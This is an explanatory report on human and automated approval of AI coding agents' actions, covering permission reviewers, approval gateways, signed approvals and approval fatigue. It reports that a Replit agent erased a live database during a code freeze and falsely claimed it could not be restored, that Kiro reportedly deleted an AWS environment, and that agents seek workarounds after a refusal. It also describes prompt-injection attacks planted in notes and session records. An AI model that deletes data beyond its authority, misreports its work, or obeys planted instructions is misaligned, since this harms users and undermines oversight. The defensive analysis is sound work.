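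The 17% represents only about nine actions, so it is a rough estimate, but these cases are the closest to the deletion of the logs. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" did not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A reviewer could also wrongly conclude that "look into the alert" authorised the deletion of several hundred files.

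*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic reported, particularly because file edits could bypass the reviewer. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which the extent of the user's authority was unclear, so their result doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use. But it suggests that Anthropic's figures depend heavily on which actions reach the reviewer.

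Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's reviewer with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own systems, so engineers may be more careful with a live server. Still, the gap is large, and auto mode let through only six commands that a tester had stopped.

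Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a comparison with Codex, which involved 720 attempts to mislead each agent with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review.

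This comparison is a limited test of the reviewers because the models were not equally vulnerable to the attacks. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03%, and Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had also released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

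Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Permanently deleting logs from an online shop's server seems to be such a change.

### Too much code for people to review

The main argument for letting agents approve changes is that people cannot keep up. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that the volume of generated code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect four to ten times as much code, and warn that reviewing it line by line would lead tired reviewers to approve it without reading. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site already involve an agent. All three sources come from companies that sell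 coding agents and benefit when customers merge more generated code, but the problem is still real. If the engineer's only colleague has 60 pull requests to review by the evening, his approval of the clean-up script may mean very little.

The argument against letting agents approve one another's changes is that this can amount to self-approval. If the same model writes and reviews the script, with the same files and under instructions that the writing agent can edit, the record will show two parties even though the change rests on one judgement. It also becomes less clear who is responsible. GitHub has held that the developer who presses the merge button is responsible for the code. When Copilot has both written and approved a pull request, that developer may be the person who asked for it, and she may have relied on Copilot's approval instead of reading the code.

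Neither argument answers the question for every change. A team could reasonably let Copilot approve corrections to its documentation, where a mistake is easy to reverse, and have a colleague approve anything that deletes data. The file-path setting allows roughly this division. However, a path is only a crude guide to risk, because a one-line change to a configuration file can shut down a service.

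Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose moving human review earlier, so that people approve the design and its safety limits before an agent writes any code. For the clean-up script, the engineer would first agree with the lawyers on which logs the company must keep and for how long. A second agent could then check the code against that decision, which would contain the information that was missing from the disk.

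## How is the power to approve kept out of the agent's reach?

Approval to delete the old logs, whether from a colleague or a second agent, protects the server only if the requesting agent cannot forge it or use it for something else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that an attacker who has taken over the agent still be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval cover exactly the action that then runs.

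Both conditions come from how banks protect accounts. A bank asks for a code from a customer's phone because a thief who has her password usually doesn't have her phone. For online payments, European rules also require the code to be tied to the amount and payee she sees, so it stops working if either changes.

Many approval steps for agents fail at least one condition. If the agent asks "Shall I continue?" in its own chat window, anyone who can write there may answer "yes". If the question reaches the engineer's phone but the agent wrote the text, she approves the agent's description of the deletion, which may leave out some of the files.

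### From request to execution

Suppose the company puts a gateway between its agents and its servers, as Zhu and colleagues propose. The gateway holds the credentials for deleting files, and the agent holds only a token that lets it submit requests. The company must also stop giving the agent the engineer's credentials, or the agent could bypass the gateway.

The agent first submits a structured request, which has fixed fields instead of a free description such as "clear some space". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields: who is acting, the action, the resource it affects, and the context. In the disk case, these might be the agent working for the engineer, deletion, a list of 340 files on the server, and the disk alert. The list matters because the approver cannot consider targets that are chosen after approval. *Authorization you build*,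 a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, points out that an agent with approval for only a goal works out the targets during execution.

The gateway computes a cryptographic digest of the request using SHA-256, the function that Kodathala and colleagues use. The digest is a string of 64 characters, however many files are on the list. The same data always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same SHA-256 digest.

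Next, the gateway applies the company's policy, which is ordinary code outside the language model. The policy allows the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. Microsoft's specification for controlling agents adds a fourth result, a warning. Raghav and colleagues write the check as Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ), where *q* is the request, Π the set of policies, *d* the decision and Γ any obligations that come with it, such as getting a person's approval. UT Austin suggests letting agents read logs automatically but having a person approve the exact content of an email or a deployment. Deleting data would need two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

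An instruction to the model cannot replace this check. In July 2025, according to UT Austin, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent about the freeze, but its credentials still gave it access to the database, and nobody saw the exact command before it ran.

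In the disk case, the policy refers the deletion to the engineer's colleague. With ASU, a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent receives only a reference number. The gateway sends a page directly to the colleague's phone, where he reads the list of files and approves the deletion with a passkey, a login key that he unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN.

The agent then asks the gateway to go ahead. The gateway checks the approval again, marks it as used, and deletes the files on the list it stored earlier. If the agent sends a different list at this point, ASU deletes nothing. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed.

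Circumstances may change after the colleague approves the deletion. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional second digest, which covers the current state of whatever the change affects. The gateway computes it before approval and again just before execution. If a program has started writing to one of the logs in the meantime, the digests differ and the gateway blocks the deletion. The agent must then request approval again.

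Finally, the gateway stores the request, the approver's name and the result in a log that the agent cannot edit. In ASU, each entry depends on the digest of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The recorded result should come from inspecting the disk, because the agent's report may be wrong. For example, the Replit agent claimed that nobody could restore the database, but a restore worked.

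A protected log can still be incomplete. In an experiment from Jing's study of privileged agents, eight programs writing to a log at the same time lost 31% of the entries. Making them take turns eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

The gateway also controls only the actions that pass through it. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply. Requiring approval before the agent sends the reply doesn't undo its reading of the records. OpenAI suggests that companies identify the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone else has to make a decision.

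### What makes an approval valid?

The record of the colleague's decision might look like the one below. The values are invented. The fields are those in UT Austin's sample record, plus a request number, a state digest and a signature.

| Field | Sample value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 2026-0417 | Confusion with another pending request |
| Action digest | 7c1e…b90a | Changes to the list of files after approval |
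| State digest | 52fd…06e3 | Deletion after the files have changed |
| Approver | M. Okafor | Approval by the requester, or by nobody in particular |
| Approved at | 14:05, 12 October 2026 | Disputes about whether approval came before the deletion |
| Expires at | 14:20, 12 October 2026 | Use of an old decision |
| Single-use number | 83b0…d17f | A second use of the same approval |
| Signature | Made with the approver's passkey | Forgery by the agent |

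Zhu and colleagues calculate the action digest as *h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*))). In the disk case, *t* is the deletion tool, *x* is the list of files, and *I*(*t*, *x*) is the expected impact, such as the number of gigabytes removed. *C* writes all of this in one standard form, and *H* computes the digest.

The standard form is necessary because two programs might write the same request differently and get different digests. Kodathala and colleagues found a small fault of this kind in an approval design from Microsoft, which writes decimal numbers in a way specific to the Python programming language. A checking program in another language could therefore reject a valid approval, but the fault doesn't let an unapproved action through. They rated Microsoft's design the strongest they tested apart from their own.

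When a command runs a script, the digest has to cover the script's content as well as the command. Otherwise, after the colleague approves running a clean-up script, someone can rewrite the script without changing the command that starts it.

The single-use number matters most for changes that do harm when repeated. Without it, an agent with approval to add 100 gigabytes of storage could add another 100 each time it presented the approval. An agent may also repeat a request just because a network fault hid the reply to its first attempt. Zhu and colleagues give each request a key, so that the gateway recognises a repeat and doesn't make the change twice.

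The expiry time limits how much can happen between the decision and the action. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes, so if the lawyers ask staff an hour later to keep the logs, the agent can no longer use the colleague's approval to delete them. A longer period would be more convenient when a change has to wait until the server is quiet, but the colleague would know less about the conditions in which the change would run.

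The signature requires a credential that the agent doesn't have. The colleague's phone signs with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. In *Agent Authenticator*, the approver signs a digest of the specific action. The agent's statement to the server also shows whether a person approved that action or the agent was acting within limits that a person had signed earlier.

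Where the approver keeps the key matters more than the type of key. Kodathala and colleagues say that a passkey on the machine where the agent runs gives no independence, because an attacker who controls the agent may control that machine too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that proof of the engineer's login identifies the user but doesn't authorise what the agent does, and concludes that no type of credential is sufficient alone.

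With the approver's name, the gateway can disregard the requester's own approval, as GitHub does, and an auditor can see whom to question. A shared account called "operations" would serve neither purpose. The signature proves only that the colleague's phone signed this digest, not that he read the list. The passkey doesn't display what it signs, so he relies on the gateway's page to show him the right request.

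The content of that page makes a large difference, at least to automatic approvers. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 language models a request to send an email with an extra recipient that the agent's description left out. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown a summary that the gateway built from the request itself. Across the wider set of tests, the gateway's summary raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

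The experiments involved no human participants, so they don't show how often a human approver would notice an extra recipient or file. Showing the summary on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over showing it on the agent's machine, provided that trusted code produced the summary. A phone should still help if an attacker controls the whole machine.

Developers often build agents with toolkits that include a pause for approval, but the pause may lack these properties. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits and could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the link intact, one kept it partly intact, and the other four allowed the action to change after approval. Five mechanisms accepted the same approval a second time after the researchers restored the agent's work to an earlier state. None of the toolkits appeared to produce a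 signed record that an outsider could verify. These findings describe default behaviour, and a careful team can close several of the gaps itself.

### Jing's test of these safeguards

Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, from September 2026, gives some indication of how much each check contributes. Jing built a system with separate parts for planning, checking, executing and auditing an agent's actions, then compared eight variants, from direct execution without checks to the full system inside a sandbox, on a benchmark of 313 cases. Some cases are harmless tasks, while others involve dangerous commands, changes to an action after its approval, or attempts to reuse an approval.

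Checking file contents just before execution raised the number of post-approval changes the system blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%). Making each approval valid only once raised the share of blocked replays (attempts to reuse an approval) from 77.8% to 100%.

Because of a programming fault, Jing's own system once accepted approvals that had already been used. Reviewing the design had not revealed the fault, and Jing found it only by submitting a used approval again. A company that installs a gateway could run the same test on a harmless file.

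The safeguards were less effective against dangerous commands that Jing had written to get past the controls. With direct execution, 98.3% of these commands got through. The full system let through 30.8% without the sandbox and 7.7% with it. The check on file content made no difference here because nobody had altered the commands after approval. So an approval system still needs limits on what the agent can reach.

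The full system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). All six refusals happened because the sandbox blocked writes to some directories that the approval policy allowed, so a company could probably avoid many of them by giving both the same limits.

Jing also tested whether an instruction could do the same job. Jing told three models to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge a sample of 150 cases five times each. Jing reports that the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, but the headline figures count a request for confirmation as execution because Jing assumes the agent will grant its own request.

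That assumption is reasonable for an agent working alone, but if a person is there to answer, a model that asks for confirmation has followed its instructions. For example, by Jing's count, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous command. Yet across all its calls, including harmless ones, it asked for confirmation about a third of the time and never refused outright. The 78.1% therefore doesn't show how often models would have gone ahead without asking.

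The models' inconsistency is a better reason not to rely on the instruction. When a model judged the same case five times, its answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a policy written as code gives the same answer to the same request.

Jing alone wrote the paper, a preprint, and designed both the system and the benchmark that tests it. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and most of the figures show what the system would have permitted, not what the commands did. When Jing ran a set of the dangerous commands, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect (7.6%). That is close to the predicted rate, but Jing had predicted none of those five cases. The gains from content checks and single use are plausible because both mechanisms are simple, but their size depends on which cases Jing chose.

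### When nobody answers

The colleague may be asleep when the request arrives, so the gateway needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do if he hasn't answered by then. This waiting limit differs from the expiry time in the record, which applies only after he has approved.

When nobody answers a request to delete something, the safest rule is to refuse it. Jing's system treats an unanswered request as refused after a fixed time and doesn't attribute the refusal to anyone. UT Austin also warns against treating an operator's absence as permission. It recommends that a blocked agent report why it stopped, what state it found and what it would propose next. In the disk case, the disk would continue to fill after a refusal, but the agent could meanwhile propose something easier to reverse, such as moving the logs to other storage.

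A computer can also fail to return an answer. Suppose the policy requires the gateway to check the lawyers' list of records that staff must keep, but the list is unavailable. The gateway can't determine whether the logs are on it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a search that finds nothing from one that fails, and argues that an agent should never treat a failed search as a "no". In Song's example, an agent that approves product reviews leaves them pending when the policy service is down.

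Escalating the request to a deputy avoids some of the delay. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends a backup approver for higher-risk changes when the first approver doesn't respond. The deputy needs the authority to approve the deletion and enough knowledge to judge it. The gateway should forward the original request to the deputy so that the agent cannot reword it.

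AWS allows automatic approval of low-risk changes after a timeout, arguing that staff may drop a change or bypass the process if they have to wait for days. But this guidance covers changes to the agents themselves, such as new prompts or tools, not changes that agents make to live systems. It is also unclear which changes the timeout applies to, because AWS requires only automated tests for its lowest-risk group, so those changes have no human approver to wait for.

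Automatic approval would be harder to justify for an agent's own requests, because the agent would get permission whenever it asked while nobody was available. This could happen without any intention of avoiding review, for example if a job starts at three in the morning. The record would name no approver, and the request would do little more than notify people and delay the change. If the company is willing to let a type of change go ahead without an answer, a named person can authorise that type in advance and set its limits.

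## When does approval of each action fail?

An agent that still has an engineer's credentials can bypass the gateway without requesting approval. Even when the agent does request it, the approval means little if the colleague presses "approve" without reading the list of files. In an outage at Amazon in December 2025, the approval step seems to have been missing, although Amazon disputes much of what the press reported. The evidence on careless approval is broader and comes from usage records, surveys and a few experiments.

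### The Amazon outage of December 2025

AWS makes a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's account of the dispute, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, settings and data a service runs on, so deleting it takes the service down until someone rebuilds it.

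Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which a human error had made broader than expected. The newspaper reported that no second person approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

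Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February. The company said that the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. It also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment.

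The two sides largely agree about the permissions but differ over whether to blame the agent or the person who configured the role. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But, as in the disk case, an agent used the engineer's rights. Neither side has published anything that shows whether an engineer working alone would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

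It is also unclear whether anyone saw the command before it ran. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, so either the engineer had changed that setting or the engineer approved the command. The employee's remark about a lack of intervention suggests that the setting had been changed. If the engineer approved the command instead, the case is partly one of careless approval. Either way, the engineer operating the agent would have been its only approver.

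AWS afterwards introduced what it calls mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that AWS had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. Because the wording refers to access rather than individual actions, a colleague might only have to agree that an engineer may enter the production system, and the engineer's agent could then delete something there without further review. The colleague might still notice that the role is too broad, the fault Amazon identified.

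Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. That restriction would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had been paying attention.

### The disputed rule on senior sign-off

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026, including one in March in which more than 22,000 users reported problems. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, recounts a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology. Treadwell reportedly wrote that a weekly meeting would introduce further safeguards, including a rule that more senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

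Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed, and its own post called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and none had involved AI-written code. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2026), someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the meeting document before the meeting. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood a proposal. There is no public evidence that anyone ever applied the rule, so the episode cannot show whether senior sign-off works.

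Such a rule might not have prevented the one incident that did involve an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who knew the system well might have spotted the mistake, but one who checked the same wiki would probably have approved the change. Amazon updated its internal guidance. It also said that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have, a fault that better approval would not fix.

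Amazon seems to have slowed some changes down. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme for roughly 335 critical retail systems, including those for ordering and payments. The programme was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes while the company worked on longer-term safeguards.

### Approving without looking

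Users of Claude Code accept nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% early on and 97% by August 2026. It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. A rate of 97% is compatible with careful review if most requests are harmless, as they probably are.

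Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because it measured what people did with a command known to be dangerous. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a difference between the testers, since those who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Even the early rate was low, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

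Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of harm, and Anthropic sells the product that did better.

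Many users turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole scripting language, such as Python, so the agent can run almost anything without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users ran the agent with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to supervise code, which a developer can correct later, but it is much less useful for a deletion that takes only a second.

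*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust. People may approve out of habit, or because they are tired or need to deliver something. This matters for "don't ask again" buttons, because a tired user's clicks are a poor guide to what she would allow if she thought about it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, so warnings alone may not help.

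The survey relies on what developers said about themselves, and the researchers did not seek a representative sample. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered implausibly fast. Still, the contrast between code and actions is plausible. Code stays in the repository, where someone can read it again, while a command may delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. In the disk case, an engineer might read every line of the new clean-up script, yet approve the command that deletes the logs with little thought because it is one of many prompts.

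*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people don't report deletions that a prompt prevented. But they show that the two problems reinforce each other, because users who learn nothing from the prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

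### Approval by outside boards

A company might respond to careless approval by giving the decision to someone more senior or further from the work. Many companies already do this for changes that people make, sending them to a change advisory board (CAB), a group that meets to review proposed changes from several teams.

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) has studied whether this helps by surveying people who build and operate software about how their teams work and how well they deliver. DORA asks whether changes can reach production without manual approval, whether an outside body has to approve them, whether the team relies on peer review, and whether team members understand the approval process. It then looks for statistical links between the answers and the team's results, such as how quickly changes reach customers and what share of them cause failures.

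*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported an early version of the finding. According to a passage quoted by Kosli, which sells change-management software, teams with external approval delivered changes more slowly, deployed less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report also linked formal external review to slower delivery and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures.

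DORA's explanation is that board members may be too far from a change to understand its implications, and that waiting for a board makes teams release changes in larger batches. Larger batches are riskier because more things can go wrong at once, and it is harder to tell which change caused a fault. DORA says its data supported this explanation.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found, in separate research, that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not correlated with better availability or fewer failed changes. However, effective change management as a whole was strongly correlated with better availability, so the first finding does not justify dropping review.

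Correlations like these can't show whether boards prevent failures. DORA notes that organisations often add heavier approvals after their systems become unstable, so teams with boards may have had more failures to begin with. For example, a board might reduce the failure rate of changes to an old billing system from 20% to 15%. If 15% of changes also fail at a team with a newer system and no board, a survey of the two teams would find no difference, even though the board had prevented a quarter of the billing team's failures.

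The link between boards and slower delivery has the same weakness, because regulated companies with old systems might be slow with or without a board. It is easier to believe that the board causes the delay, though, since a change that waits for a fortnightly meeting takes longer. The surveys also depend on people's judgements of their own teams, and someone who resents the board may rate its effects harshly.

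There is more direct evidence that boards seldom refuse changes. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, reviewed about a million changes at several firms. According to a passage reproduced on sysdesign-wiki, boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected no changes in 2019. As with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate may partly reflect good requests, because teams that must explain a change to a board may prepare more carefully or hold back their worst ideas. But a board that rejects nothing for a year is probably not examining requests closely.

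All of this research concerns changes by human teams, and it may not carry over to agents. An agent can propose dozens of changes in a day, so a board would delay it more than it delays a human team. But light review by a colleague is safer for a human's change than for an agent's, because a human author usually understands her change and can answer for it.

DORA's advice is compatible with separation of duties, because the approver is still someone other than the author. It recommends that a peer close enough to the work to judge it approve each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the peer misses. It also warns against treating all changes alike. In the disk case, the peer would be an engineer who knows the shop's servers and can call the lawyers.

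### What a reviewer needs to see

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For the full disk, that might be:

`find /var/log/shop -name "*.gz" -mtime +120 -delete`

An engineer can work out from this command that it deletes compressed files more than 120 days old, but not that there are 340 of them, that no backup exists, or that the lawyers may need them. A command that runs a script can be even less informative, because the prompt shows only the script's name.

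Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people decide when they see more information. In their example, an agent is supposed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asking permission to send it. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to know what the file contains and what the user originally asked for.

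The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
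| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step only rearranged that information, and its effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new arrangement did 7.9 percentage points better, with a likely range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

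The experiment probably overstates how well all four screens work. Half of the requests were bad, far more than an engineer would see at work, and each reviewer judged at most a dozen after the practice round. Reviewers who see one bad request among hundreds are likely to miss more. Even in the experiment, people with the best screen approved about a quarter of the bad requests. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as people who read the log.

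The consequence shown on the reviewer's screen also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues take it from a recorder that tracks which files the agent used to make other files, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitoring system behind the screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would get no help with the rest, and might be less careful because the screen showed nothing unusual.

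The deletion request should say that it would remove 340 named files from one server, and how much space this would free, before it gives the command. It should also quote the engineer's original instruction, "look into the alert", so that the colleague can see that she never asked for a deletion.

The agent should tell the reviewer what it has not found out. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends telling the reviewer what they are deciding, which measurements support the proposed action, what it will affect, and what happens if they refuse or do nothing. Here the colleague needs to know how fast the disk is filling, whether any program is using the logs, and that nobody has asked the lawyers. If the disk will take a week to fill, he can refuse and wait for the lawyers' answer. Elastic also advises requiring approval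 immediately before the first step that increases the impact, so that the agent can gather this information without interrupting anyone.

A reviewer also needs to know whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show this, along with how the user can undo the action. Deleting logs without a backup is permanent, while moving them to cheaper storage is easy to reverse, yet both might appear as a one-line command that changes files. If the agent had to state how to undo each action, a reviewer would have reason to look more closely when it couldn't, and the agent might propose moving the logs instead.

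The same study reports that agents look for a workaround after a refusal. Reviewers should therefore see recent refusals too. Otherwise, the colleague might refuse the deletion at two o'clock and another engineer might approve a slightly different version at three.

### Where individual approval is still better

Reviewers needed 33 seconds per request with the best screen. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes. Few teams would keep that up, so teams need to decide which requests warrant that much time.

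*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) suggests sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules would then block the dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person would decide the rest. If a rule wrongly treats a deletion as harmless, no one reviews it. An action that someone has to approve every week may be better handled as a standard change, which is approved in advance.

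People seem to take more care over fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users accept 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections may be requests for a different design rather than safety objections, so the figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans, but it does show that the same group of users will say no when a request is worth reading. The plan still has to name the files, not just a goal.

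Individual approval is better when the right decision depends on something no rule covers, or when a mistake would be permanent or would affect someone else. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic reviewer for all his own coding, but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams. All three conditions apply to deleting the shop's logs. The server has no record of the lawyers' interest in them, nobody could restore them, and the loss would affect people other than those receiving the alert.

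## How does a pre-approved standard change differ from a case-by-case exception?

Deleting the shop's logs requires a new decision each time, but moving them to cheaper storage may not, because the lawyers can still read the files and an engineer can move them back. Suppose the shop runs on several dozen servers and a disk fills up most days. A colleague who approves the same move every day soon has nothing new to consider. The company could authorise the move once, as a standard change, and let the agent run it whenever a disk is nearly full.

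Someone in a hurry could also get the agent to move the files without anyone looking at the request, by making an exception and telling it to skip the review just this once. Unlike a standard change, which applies a rule that the company has agreed, an exception suspends one.

### What counts as a standard change

ServiceNow expects a standard change to be low-risk and fairly common, with a documented procedure and a history of success. AWS's *Change and release management* adds a defined trigger, which for an AI agent might be an alert that a disk is 85% full. Nobody needs to approve each run because, as Atlassian explains, the process has already been assessed for risk and approved, but that reasoning holds only while each run resembles what people assessed.

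AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* warns that people may confuse a standard change with what ITIL calls a change model, a repeatable approach to managing one type of change. A company could have a change model for database upgrades and still require approval for every upgrade, whereas a standard change is approved in advance.

According to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, the change authority, or approver, can be a person, a group or an automated mechanism, so a program may clear each run of a standard change. A program that compares a request with a procedure someone has approved is applying that person's decision, unlike an agent that judges its own request. ITIL has since reached Version 5. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reports that the ITIL 4 practice guides stayed unchanged at first, and that updates planned for the second half of 2026 would add established uses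 of AI to some of them.

Organisations that share the definition still apply it differently. WashU IT, at Washington University in St. Louis, gives virus updates and new computers for a department as examples of standard changes, but it treats changes that recur on a predictable schedule as normal changes, which go to its change board. Wesleyan University's *Change Management Policy* counts even operating-system upgrades on servers as standard unless they carry an unusual risk. An agent would have much more freedom under Wesleyan's policy, although both institutions use the same three types of change.

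### From proposal to withdrawal

A standard change usually begins as a normal change. The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* requires staff to submit it as a normal change first. Once the change has standard status, the university's software automatically approves each request for it. Stanford University's *Completing Standard Change Template Proposal* asks for sample changes that show the work is low-risk and highly successful. ServiceNow's *Propose a standard change template* (2026) describes a similar form, where a technician can list past requests for the change management team to examine.

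None of them sets a minimum number of past successes, and a short record is weak evidence that a change is reliable. If each run has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 20 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 such runs the limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. The proposer may also submit only the runs that went well, so the reviewers should ask for every past run, including the failures.

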